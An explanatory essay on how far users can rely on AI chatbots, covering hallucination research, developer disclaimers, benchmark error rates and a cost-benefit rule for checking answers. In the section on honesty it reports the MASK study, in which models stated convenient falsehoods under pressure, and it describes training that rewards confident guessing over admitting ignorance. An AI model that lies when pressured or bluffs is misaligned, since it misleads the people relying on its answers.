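# Trusting a chatbot that its developer calls unreliable: how users should, and do, calibrate their reliance

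## What does it mean to depend on a chatbot whose maker calls it unreliable?

AI chatbots are programs that answer questions and carry out written requests in ordinary language. More than a billion people use them, often for questions that matter, and the companies that build them tell users that the answers may be false. OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. Less than two weeks later, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in Twitter posts that VentureBeat reproduced that ChatGPT was "good enough at some things to create a misleading impression of greatness". He said it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important and that OpenAI had "lots of work to do on robustness and truthfulness". He recommended it for creative inspiration and advised against it for factual queries.

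Altman gave similar warnings later. Fortune (2023) quoted his description of GPT-4, the next major model, as "still flawed, still limited". In June 2025, on OpenAI's own podcast, he said that people had "a very high degree of trust in ChatGPT", which he found interesting because AI hallucinates, the industry's word for producing plausible but false statements. NDTV's *Don't Trust That Much* quotes him as saying, "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much". In October 2026, *Sam Altman Warns Against Treating AI Chatbots as Religious Authorities* (Puri, 2026) reported that he had also warned against letting chatbots replace human judgement. The models improved greatly over those four years, and people kept using them for factual questions, which Altman had advised against in 2022. Whether they are wrong to do so depends on what kind of unreliability the warnings concern and what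 people do with the answers.

### Why a false answer reads like a true one

A chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, the function assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. Developers first set the numbers in pretraining, by fitting the model's probabilities to a huge body of written text, then adjust them in post-training so that the output suits people who ask questions. Some chatbots also search the web and add what they find to the text, but they still generate the answer word by word. The same calculation produces both right and wrong dates, in the same grammar and tone. The Decoder's *OpenAI founder warns against ChatGPT use for important matters* lists invented facts first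 among ChatGPT's faults, followed by the confident, polished wording in which they appear and the lack of any indication of how reliable they are.

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

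Their explanation starts from the difference between spelling, which follows patterns that a model can learn, and birthdays, which follow none. To make this precise they turn the model into a judge. They imagine a test set, half valid statements and half random errors, and count a statement as "accepted" when the model gives it more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model generates errors must then be at least about twice the rate at which it misjudges statements in this test, less some corrections that are small when wrong statements far outnumber right ones. For patternless facts this yields a floor. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. (Statisticians use the share of items seen only once to estimate how much they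 have not seen at all.)

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, for example by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Developers who tune models to score well on such tests are therefore selecting for guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the human raters whose preferences steer post-training often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. If so, a chatbot sounds confident partly because training rewarded confidence for its own sake, and its tone is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

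Better tests might therefore help, though there may be a limit to how much. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but such a model would be useless. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know".

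### Robustness, truthfulness and honesty

The shortcomings in robustness and truthfulness that Altman named in 2022 are separate. Robustness means keeping the same quality of answer when the wording, topic or situation changes. The birthday answers fail an even easier test, because the date changed even when the wording stayed the same. Truthfulness means saying what is true. A chatbot could be robust but untruthful if it gave everyone the same wrong date however they phrased the question.

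Honesty, a third property, concerns how a statement relates to the speaker's own information. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if it states only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but neither property alone guarantees truthfulness.

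Suppose a chatbot learned from text that gives a museum's closing time as six o'clock, but the museum now closes at five. If the chatbot answers "six", its answer is honest but false. If a rival attraction runs the chatbot and has instructed it to make the museum sound inconvenient, it might answer "five" instead, which is dishonest even though it happens to be true. Honesty also requires the chatbot to convey how certain it is. If its information barely favours six over five, it can honestly say "probably six", but a flat "six" would misrepresent that information.

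All this supposes that a language model has something like beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. They gave each model a task in which a false statement would be convenient, then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. They counted a lie whenever the statement made under pressure contradicted the neutral answers. None of the 30 models they tested was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those built with more computing power were more accurate about the facts and, if anything, less honest. These figures do not show how often chatbots lie in everyday use, because the models date from early 2025 and were tested under deliberate pressure that most users' questions do not apply. They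 are still a reason not to assume that a more knowledgeable chatbot is a more honest one. The three birthdays would not count as lies on this test, because answers that change from one attempt to the next reveal no belief to contradict.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as undefined in practice when researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard for much the same reason, because far more people can check a statement against the facts than against a model's internals. A user can call a museum to check what a chatbot said about it, but has no such way to find out whether the chatbot was sincere or whether its "probably" reflects any actual uncertainty.

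### Trust and reliance

Altman's 2022 posts were about relying on ChatGPT, and the 2025 remark was about trusting it. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery, the engineers John Lee and Katrina See distinguish trust from reliance. They treat reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. A user trusts a chatbot when they expect its answers to be right or sincere, and relies on it when they let an answer determine what they believe or do.

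Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but don't have time to switch it on. People can also rely on a system they don't trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system. A user in a hurry may well copy out an answer without much faith in it. A survey in which people call chatbots untrustworthy therefore doesn't show how often they act on the answers.

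Philosophers often draw the line between trust and reliance elsewhere. Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* holds that trusting someone means relying on their good will. Its example of mere reliance is Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in, they would have had reason to feel disappointed but not betrayed. On this view, people can rely on a chatbot much as they rely on a clock, but any trust would be in the company that runs it. Altman seems to have had this sort of trust in mind on the podcast when he said it would be a "trust destroying moment" if OpenAI altered ChatGPT's answers for whoever paid more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry records objections to Baier's account, including that people seem to trust strangers without presuming any good will. Lee and See's definition avoids this dispute and suits a machine,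 which may have no will at all.

Trust should match what a machine can do, which Lee and See call calibrated trust. People who trust a machine too much fail to step in when it goes wrong. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Too little trust makes people forgo real help, as paper-mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers. Lee and See also say trust should be specific, varying with the machine's different functions and from one moment to the next. This is hard for chatbot users, because a chatbot can be reliable on spelling and very unreliable on birthdays in the same conversation.

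The corresponding terms for behaviour apply to single answers. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, underreliance is rejecting or ignoring right ones, and appropriate reliance is accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. If a chatbot answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, a person who accepts every answer overrelies ten times, and a person who rejects every answer underrelies 90 times. A third person knows that the chatbot is right nine times in ten and so accepts nine answers in ten, chosen at random. This person's overall trust matches the chatbot's reliability, but on average they accept 81 right answers and reject one wrong answer. That makes 82 good decisions, compared with 90 for the person who accepts everything.

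The third person lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The same distinction applies to a chatbot's statements about its own certainty. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A chatbot that attached "90% sure" to each of the hundred answers would be perfectly calibrated, but its users would be no better at picking out the ten errors.

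### Doubting, checking and acting

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments with chatbots and similar systems, distinguishes between skepticism, verification and reliance in how users respond to an answer. Skepticism is recognising that the answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, and the attempt can fail. Reliance is the answer's final effect on the user's decision.

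Checking one chatbot's answer against another's can fail. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year (2002, 2005 and 2007), and all the titles and years were wrong. A user who doubted the first answer and asked a second chatbot would have learned that the two disagreed, which is useful, but would still not have had the title. If the second chatbot had repeated the first one's error, the user would have become more confident in a wrong answer. The university library's catalogue would have been a better place to check.

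People can also skip steps, using an answer they suspect is wrong or rejecting it without checking. Rejecting it may feel prudent, but they lose a correct answer whenever their suspicion was mistaken. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, while few directly measured doubt or checking. This makes the results hard to interpret. If participants follow fewer wrong answers after a change to the screen, they may have checked more or just become warier of every answer. Only in the first case have they got better at telling good answers from bad.

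Something has to prompt a user to doubt an answer, and Blanchard and colleagues distinguish two such triggers. One is a feature of the answer itself, such as an implausible claim or a contradiction. The other is the knowledge that a certain kind of content, such as citations or figures, is especially error-prone. The first is often missing because false answers are as fluent and confident as true ones, and the second is available only to users who know where the system tends to fail.

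A general warning that answers may be wrong provides neither trigger, because it does not indicate which answers are wrong. In the example, it applies equally to the 90 right answers and the ten wrong ones. A user who takes it seriously can check every answer, which uses up much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save, or can become more suspicious of every answer, which leads to rejecting right answers along with wrong ones. Altman's 2022 posts were more specific, since they at least distinguished factual queries from creative ones. But they do not help a person who has just asked for a date tell whether the one they received is correct.

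## What do developers warn users about, and how often are chatbots wrong?

Most users see a short notice near the box where they type, but never a chief executive's posts. Those who look further can find a help page, terms of use and sometimes a technical note. These texts differ a good deal in how much information they contain about where the chatbot goes wrong.

The notice by the message box is the hardest warning to avoid. For years, OpenAI has kept a line under ChatGPT's message box saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. In a transparency note about its chatbot Copilot, Microsoft (2026) writes that it also reminds people in the interface that Copilot can make mistakes. Such a notice is the same whether the user asks for a limerick or a drug dose.

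### Help pages and terms of use

OpenAI's help-centre page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* is much more specific. It warns that ChatGPT can get definitions, dates and facts wrong, invent quotations, studies and citations, and answer ambiguous or complex questions overconfidently. It adds that "confidence isn't reliability", that the model may present one point of view as the absolute truth, and that it may make up an answer when asked whether it wrote a particular text. OpenAI advises users to treat ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source" and always to verify quotations, data, technical information and references to outside documents.

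That page gives readers one of the triggers for doubt that Blanchard and colleagues describe, the knowledge that a certain kind of content is error-prone. But its list of things to verify covers much of what people want from a factual answer and does not rank the items, so a reader with time to check only one cannot tell from the page whether a quotation or a date is more likely to be wrong. OpenAI points to web search as a partial remedy. ChatGPT can search by default, and answers that draw on a search can cite their sources, but OpenAI still advises users to open the links when accuracy matters.

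In a note dated 18 August 2026, Microsoft similarly warns people who use Copilot with a personal account that it may make up content that sounds reasonable, and that it may misrepresent a web page even when the page is authoritative. Microsoft adds that Copilot works best in English and is no replacement for professional help with mental health.

The note also defines performance broadly, to mean that the application "performs as users expect". Microsoft says that developers often define an AI system's performance by its accuracy, but it uses the broader definition because two people may disagree about how useful the same Copilot output is. This definition suits a poem or the tone of an email better than a museum's closing time, which is right or wrong whatever the user expected. Microsoft gives no rate of factual error under this heading.

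The terms of use give less detail but are firmer about who bears the risk. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* quotes OpenAI's terms, under which users agree not to make ChatGPT's answers their "sole source of truth" or use them in place of a professional's advice. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asks the same of its users in its terms, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warns that outputs "may not always be accurate". Google's terms include a similar warning, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026).

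The phrase "sole source" in OpenAI's terms still allows some reliance on ChatGPT. A user who finds the same date in ChatGPT and in an encyclopaedia has complied with the terms. Read literally, the terms also allow a user to rely on a date that ChatGPT and a second chatbot both get wrong.

### Copilot "for entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft went further than its competitors. In its terms for the consumer version of Copilot, which took effect on 24 October 2025, it takes three different positions on how far users should rely on the chatbot. Microsoft (2025) first tells users to apply their judgement and check the information before they make decisions or act. Later, under a heading in capital letters, it describes Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and then tells users, "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice."

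These positions are hard to reconcile. The first allows a user to act on an important answer after checking it, which the second appears to rule out. The third, taken literally, would make Copilot unsuitable for any factual question, yet the same document sets rules for buying products through Copilot and for having it carry out tasks for the user.

The clause went largely unnoticed until early April 2026, when users spotted it and posted it on social media. ITPro reported that some joked that it sounded like the small print of psychics and ghost hunters. A Microsoft spokesperson told PCMag that the wording was "legacy language" from when Copilot began as a search companion in Bing. The spokesperson said it no longer reflected how people used Copilot and that Microsoft would change it in the next update.

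That explanation is only partly right. The phrase was old. ITPro traced it to 2023 versions of the terms, which described the services as being "for entertainment purposes" and warned that they might generate incorrect information. But when Microsoft rewrote the terms in October 2025, which it said was to make them "clearer and simpler", it kept the phrase and added the word "only".

The headline of The Next Web's article overstates the mismatch between the clause and Copilot's price. The $30 a month it cites is what businesses pay per user for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into Microsoft's office software, and the article itself notes that the clause does not apply to that version. Consumers could also pay for Copilot, at prices reaching tens of dollars a month, so there was still a mismatch. The article reports that legal analysts most often read the clause as a lawyer's overdone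 attempt to limit Microsoft's liability.

Microsoft released a new Copilot app on 18 August 2026, and the Copilot terms of use still apply to people who sign in with a personal account. Microsoft also revised its general Services Agreement, effective 30 September. Its summary of those changes mentions a renamed Copilot section and a clarification of which versions the agreement covers, but not the entertainment clause. That clause is in the separate Copilot terms, so its absence from the summary does not show whether Microsoft has kept its promise to change it.

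The Services Agreement does contain a more informative restriction than the clause. It bars users from relying on Microsoft's AI services "without appropriate human oversight" for decisions that may seriously affect anyone's legal or financial position, job or life opportunities, or human rights, according to the text captured on 30 September by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. This at least identifies the decisions that worry the company, but a user asking about their own tax return would have to work out that the restriction applies to them.

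### The same products in advertisements and in answers

The entertainment clause looked absurd mainly because Microsoft sells Copilot for work. Its support pages describe Copilot as a way to "move from idea to finished work", and in November 2026 its website's description was "AI built to help you get things done". In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, OpenAI credits the model with unrivalled speed, accuracy and judgement in the most demanding professional work, but the help page recommends ChatGPT for first drafts.

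A developer can truthfully advertise its chatbot's accuracy and also warn that it makes mistakes, since even the most accurate chatbot available may be wrong quite often. But a buyer who reads both learns only that the product is better than others and imperfect. It could still get one answer in ten wrong, or one in a thousand.

Warnings within chatbots' answers, where they could be most specific, have also become rarer. Early chatbots often said in medical answers that they were not doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave successive generations of models the same medical questions and images and searched the outputs for such disclaimers. The share of language models' answers with a disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. For interpretations of medical images, the share fell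 from about 20% in 2023 to about 1%.

These figures measure only whether answers included a disclaimer, and the quality of the advice may well have improved over the same years. A disclaimer on every medical answer would not help users distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But unlike the notice under the message box, it would alert them that this topic calls for more care than the last one did.

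### How often a model guesses when it does not know

Users have to get error rates from people who test the models. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, tests for the fault that the help pages describe, which is giving a false answer instead of admitting ignorance. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain that they designed the test to penalise wrong guesses because most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues make the same complaint. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and the model must write out each answer instead of picking it from a list. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences, and the humanities and social sciences.

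In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, graders label each response correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark reports three figures from these labels. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect responses divided by the total number of incorrect, partly correct and unattempted ones. The net score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards correct answers, penalises incorrect ones and ignores unattempted questions, so a model with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers scores zero.

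The hallucination rates of leading models differ widely. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (the effort setting controls how much computation the model uses for an answer). In late October it had measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort, and Gemini 4 Argon had 4%.

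The first figure means that Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 59% of its answers are false. Users need to know the share of the answers given that are wrong, which also depends on accuracy.

Let *a* be the accuracy and *h* the hallucination rate. The model answers a fraction *a* of the questions correctly, which leaves 1 − *a*. It gives wrong answers to a fraction *h* of those, or (1 − *a*)*h* of the total. Leaving aside the partly correct answers, the share of given answers that are wrong is therefore

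(1 − *a*)*h* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*).

At a hypothetical accuracy of 50%, a model with Astra's hallucination rate would answer 50 of 100 questions correctly and between 29 and 30 wrongly, so about 37% of its answers would be wrong. A model with the same accuracy and Argon's rate would answer two questions wrongly, or about 4% of its answers, and would leave the other 48 without a full answer. The table repeats the calculation for easier sets of questions, using accuracies that are also hypothetical.

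| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among those given, if accuracy is 50% | If accuracy is 80% | If accuracy is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 37% | 13% | 3% |
| 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 33% | 11% | 2.6% |
| 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 10% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |

In the table, how much a model knows matters about as much as how readily it guesses. A model that guesses freely still gives few wrong answers if it knows nearly everything a user asks about. The table assumes that a model guesses as readily on easier questions as on harder ones, which may not be true.

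The published scores for one leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, are enough to estimate the share of its answers that are wrong. It has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description suggests, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It therefore answered about 91 of every hundred questions, and about 13% of those answers, or roughly one in eight, were wrong. Of the 21 questions per hundred that it didn't get right, it answered about 12 wrongly, so its hallucination rate works out at about 57%, nearly as high as Astra's.

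Conversely, a low hallucination rate does not prove that a model knows much. Artificial Analysis lists LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, with the third-lowest rate, 8%. A model can reach such a figure by declining most of the questions it cannot answer, however many those are. Which model is better for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so Fable 5.2, with 79 right and 12 wrong, beats the hypothetical model with 50 right and two wrong. If each wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right one did good, the more cautious model would come out slightly ahead.

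Hallucination rates can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, against 92% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was four points higher. The later GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, but Artificial Analysis changed the set of questions in October, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the 51%. Rates also vary with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort, compared with 11% at high effort.

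None of these numbers is an error rate for everyday use. The October revision removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, which lowered most models' scores without any model getting worse. The test also measures what a model can recall, whereas ChatGPT can normally search the web. For both reasons, chatbots should do better on ordinary questions than on this test. Scores could also be distorted if developers trained their models on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published, but this effect seems small. Across 86 models, the average difference between scores on public and private questions was 0.2 points.

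### Easy questions and questions about the news

At the other extreme, *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026 by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests models on 544 questions that are easy for humans. The researchers assembled the set starting from questions that at least one model had previously got wrong. On a single try, the five best of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% correctly.

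The researchers then applied a stricter standard, giving a model credit only if it was right on every repeated attempt and on close variants of the same question. The five models' average fell to 86%, because on roughly one question in ten, a model that succeeded on one attempt failed on another or on a slight rewording. This is a lack of robustness in the sense Altman complained of in his 2022 posts, though at a far higher level of performance. It also makes one good answer weaker evidence than it seems that a chatbot can handle that sort of question.

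Misperceived images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a person who can see the picture can often see the mistake. The errors in AA-Omniscience are more likely to deceive users. Someone who asks about an obscure point of law usually doesn't know the answer, so a false one will look to them much like a true one.

News falls somewhere between the two, because the questions are ordinary but the facts are recent, and the chatbot often has to find and summarise a report. In 2025 the BBC tested leading chatbots on questions about the news. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than half the answers contained significant errors, and around a fifth introduced factual mistakes such as wrong dates, numbers or people. About one in eight of the quotations the chatbots attributed to BBC articles were altered or made up.

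A larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, followed in October 2025. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of all answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems.

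The headline figures of both audits therefore include more than false statements, because an answer with correct facts but a missing or misleading source also counts as a significant problem. About a fifth of the answers in each audit contained factual mistakes, which is still a lot for questions about matters that news organisations had already reported. Both audits tested models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do considerably better. The altered quotations are still relevant because they show chatbots misreporting material that a publisher had made available. Web search does not remove that kind of error, and Microsoft's transparency note still warned of it in August 2026.

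### What the warnings leave out

The warnings vary less than these measurements do. Users of ChatGPT and Gemini agree to broadly similar advisories about accuracy, but on AA-Omniscience one of OpenAI's models guesses about fifteen times as often as one of Google's when it doesn't know the answer. "Can make mistakes" was true of both GPT-5.6 Sol, at 92%, and its successor, at 51%, so users could not have learned of the change from that warning.

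Developers could not fix this by printing a single error rate. As the table shows, the same model might be wrong in 37% of its answers to one set of questions and 3% of its answers to another. Depending on which questions it was drawn from, a single rate would either frighten people who ask easy questions or reassure people who should be careful. To make the figure useful, developers would have to state what sort of question it applied to and whether the chatbot had searched the web.

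Some of the material for such figures exists. Artificial Analysis publishes separate scores for each subject area and, within software engineering, for each programming language. Microsoft says it has developed ways to measure "ungrounded content" (statements the sources don't support) and updates its evaluations each time Copilot changes. Yet Microsoft's list of Copilot's limitations and OpenAI's help page both name possible faults without indicating how common they are.

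The warnings also include almost nothing about how serious a mistake can be. The Next Web reports that in August 2024, Copilot described the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as a convicted child abuser and fraudster, attributing to him the crimes he had covered for years, and gave out his home address. Microsoft blocked queries about him after a data protection complaint. Copilot's notice that it can make mistakes does not distinguish an error like this from a wrong closing time.

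## When should a user rely on an answer, and when check it?

Users don't have time to check every answer, but they will miss every error if they check none, so they have to choose which answers to check. That choice depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, and *c* the effort of checking. *L* and *c* need a common unit, such as minutes.

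A user who acts on the answer unchecked loses *pL* on average. A user who checks first pays *c* every time and still loses *L* when the answer is wrong and the check misses the error, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *d*). Checking is therefore cheaper on average when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The rule assumes that checking never leads a user to reject a right answer, and that finding an error prevents the whole loss it would have caused.

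Suppose that one answer in 20 is wrong (*p* = 0.05) and that a two-minute check finds four errors in five (*d* = 0.8). If a user asks where to find a setting in a program, a wrong answer might waste five minutes. A check then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 minutes on average, or 12 seconds, which is less than the two minutes it takes. If the user asks when a ferry leaves and a wrong answer would waste ten hours, the same check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 600 = 24 minutes on average. With these figures, checking saves time on average if a wrong answer would waste more than 50 minutes.

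An answer that passes a check can still be wrong. If five of 100 answers are wrong and the check finds four of them, one of the 96 that pass is still wrong. In the ferry example, a second check that was equally good and independent of the first would save another five minutes on average, so it would also be worth doing. A third would save only about one minute, so it would not be worth doing.

The most thorough check is not always the best one. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for chains of AI programs that pass results to one another. In that model, a stronger check is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching more errors exceeds the extra resources it uses. Suppose errors in a chatbot's answer about a ferry would waste 30 minutes on average without a check. A one-minute look at the ferry company's home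 page would find 60% of errors, and a 15-minute phone call would find 90%. The look would save 18 minutes on average, or 17 after subtracting the minute it takes. The call would save 27 minutes, or 12 after subtracting the time it takes.

A check is also worthless if its result would not change what the user does. Someone who will walk past the museum anyway has no reason to check its closing time. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) put AI models in 74 scenarios where they had to work with an imperfect partner and could test it first. In 32 of them, the best choice was to go ahead without testing, because the result either could not have improved any later decision or was worth too little to justify the test.

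False alarms weaken the case for checking further, especially when errors are rare. Suppose a tool flags 80% of invented citations but also 10% of genuine ones. If five citations in 100 are invented, it flags four of them along with nine or ten genuine ones, so deleting everything it flags would do the reference list more harm than good. If 50 are invented, it flags 40 of them and only five genuine ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of automatic citation checkers, similarly found that checkers built on language models were worth using mainly where false citations were common or where a person reviewed the flagged ones.

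### Estimating the four quantities

A user can't determine *p* from a single answer, but several things raise it. It is higher for obscure facts, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and for recent facts if the chatbot has not searched the web. Blanchard and colleagues list figures, citations, policy provisions and medical guidance as content that may be more error-prone or have higher stakes. An answer that contradicts something the user knows well is also suspect. Asking the question again in a new conversation takes little effort, and a changed answer suggests that the chatbot was guessing.

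The harm from acting on a wrong answer, *L*, depends largely on whether the user can undo the action. A refundable booking for the wrong day takes a few minutes to fix, but a missed filing deadline or a wrong dose of medicine may be impossible to put right. Errors found late also tend to do more harm, because by then the user has based other decisions on them.

A false answer can make the stakes look lower than they are. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* (Yarza Navarro-Schär) describes a lawsuit in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly classified his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor. His condition worsened over several weeks, and in July 2025 he was in intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blocked lung artery. If the allegation is true, anyone who estimated *L* from the chatbot's answers would have seen little reason to check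 them. It is safer to judge the stakes from the question, before reading the answer.

The value of *d* depends on the kind of check. Clicking a link to see whether the page exists will expose an invented source, but the user has to read the passage to find a misquotation. A second chatbot is a poor check on errors that both may have learned from the same text. The user also needs to know enough about the task to recognise a correct solution, as *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out.

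Fok and Weld also explain why *c* varies so much between tasks. Finding a way through a maze can take a long time, but checking a path that someone else has drawn takes moments. A factual answer is also quick to check when the AI shows a passage from a trusted source, such as a biography that gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm. But if an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the words that influenced it, the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the AI was right. Even in the maze, a drawn path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out. Some answers, such as a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, are impossible to verify when the user has to act on them, so *d* is close to zero however much effort the user puts in.

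### What if users don't know the numbers?

One objection is that ordinary users don't know *p* or *d*, and would be making up any exact value they gave for *p*. Published error rates depend heavily on the questions used to measure them, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to predict a language model's performance in one area from its successes and failures in another.

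Many decisions, however, are the same across a wide range of values for *p*. Suppose the user knows only that *p* is between 1% and 30%, with *d* and *c* as before. Even at 30%, checking where to find the setting saves only 1.2 minutes on average, which doesn't justify a two-minute check. Checking the ferry time is worth two minutes even at 1%, because it saves 4.8 minutes on average. To get both decisions right, the user only has to see that one error would be trivial and the other serious, and that both checks are quick.

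The exact value of *p* matters more near the break-even point, but misjudging it there loses little time. If an error would waste 50 minutes and *p* is really 10% when the user assumed 5%, skipping the check loses two minutes on average. A rough ordering may therefore be enough. Users can start with answers that are easy to check and where an error would be serious, and skip the check when it would be laborious and an error trivial.

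There is some evidence that people already weigh the effort of checking an answer against what a correct one is worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanations were easier to check and when correct answers paid more. Their behavior changed in the right direction, but this doesn't show that they checked the right amount. The experimenters also told them what a correct answer was worth, whereas a chatbot user may learn how much an error matters only after making it.

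The reply works less well for *d* than for *p*. A user who wrongly believes that a second chatbot will catch nearly every error will rank that check as easy and effective, and ordering questions by their stakes won't correct the mistake.

### When to leave the chatbot out

Users can also skip the chatbot and get the answer elsewhere. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses the equivalent choice for AI agents, which can act on a piece of stored information, verify it first or abstain. In its model, if checking takes little effort but is imperfect, it is best to act when the stakes are low, verify when they are moderate and abstain when they are high.

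The earlier numbers suggest roughly where the boundaries might lie for a person. Suppose that asking a professional takes 30 minutes and always produces the right answer, and that a user who finds an error in the chatbot's answer then has to ask the professional anyway. If acting on a wrong answer would lose the user less than 80 minutes, acting without checking loses the least time on average. Between 80 minutes and about 45 hours, the user loses the least time by checking the answer and acting on it if it passes. Above 45 hours, the one-in-a-hundred risk of error that remains after a passed check outweighs the time it takes to ask the professional, so the user should go straight to the professional.

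When the stakes are high, a check must also take clearly less time than the alternative. With the same figures, even a perfect check would have to take less than 28.5 minutes to be better than the 30-minute consultation, because one time in 20 the user would need the consultation anyway. If the only good way to verify a drug dose is to call the pharmacist, the user may as well ask the pharmacist in the first place.

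### What a signal adds to a warning

Suppose that ten of a chatbot's next 100 answers are wrong and a user has time to check 20. A general warning does not indicate which 20 to choose. If the user picks them at random, they will contain two errors on average. Now suppose that the chatbot also displays a signal, such as a mark beside doubtful answers, and that it marks 20 answers containing eight of the ten errors. The same 20 checks, aimed at the marked answers, find eight errors instead of two. (Both figures assume that a check always finds an error that is there. If it finds four in five, they fall to 1.6 and 6.4.)

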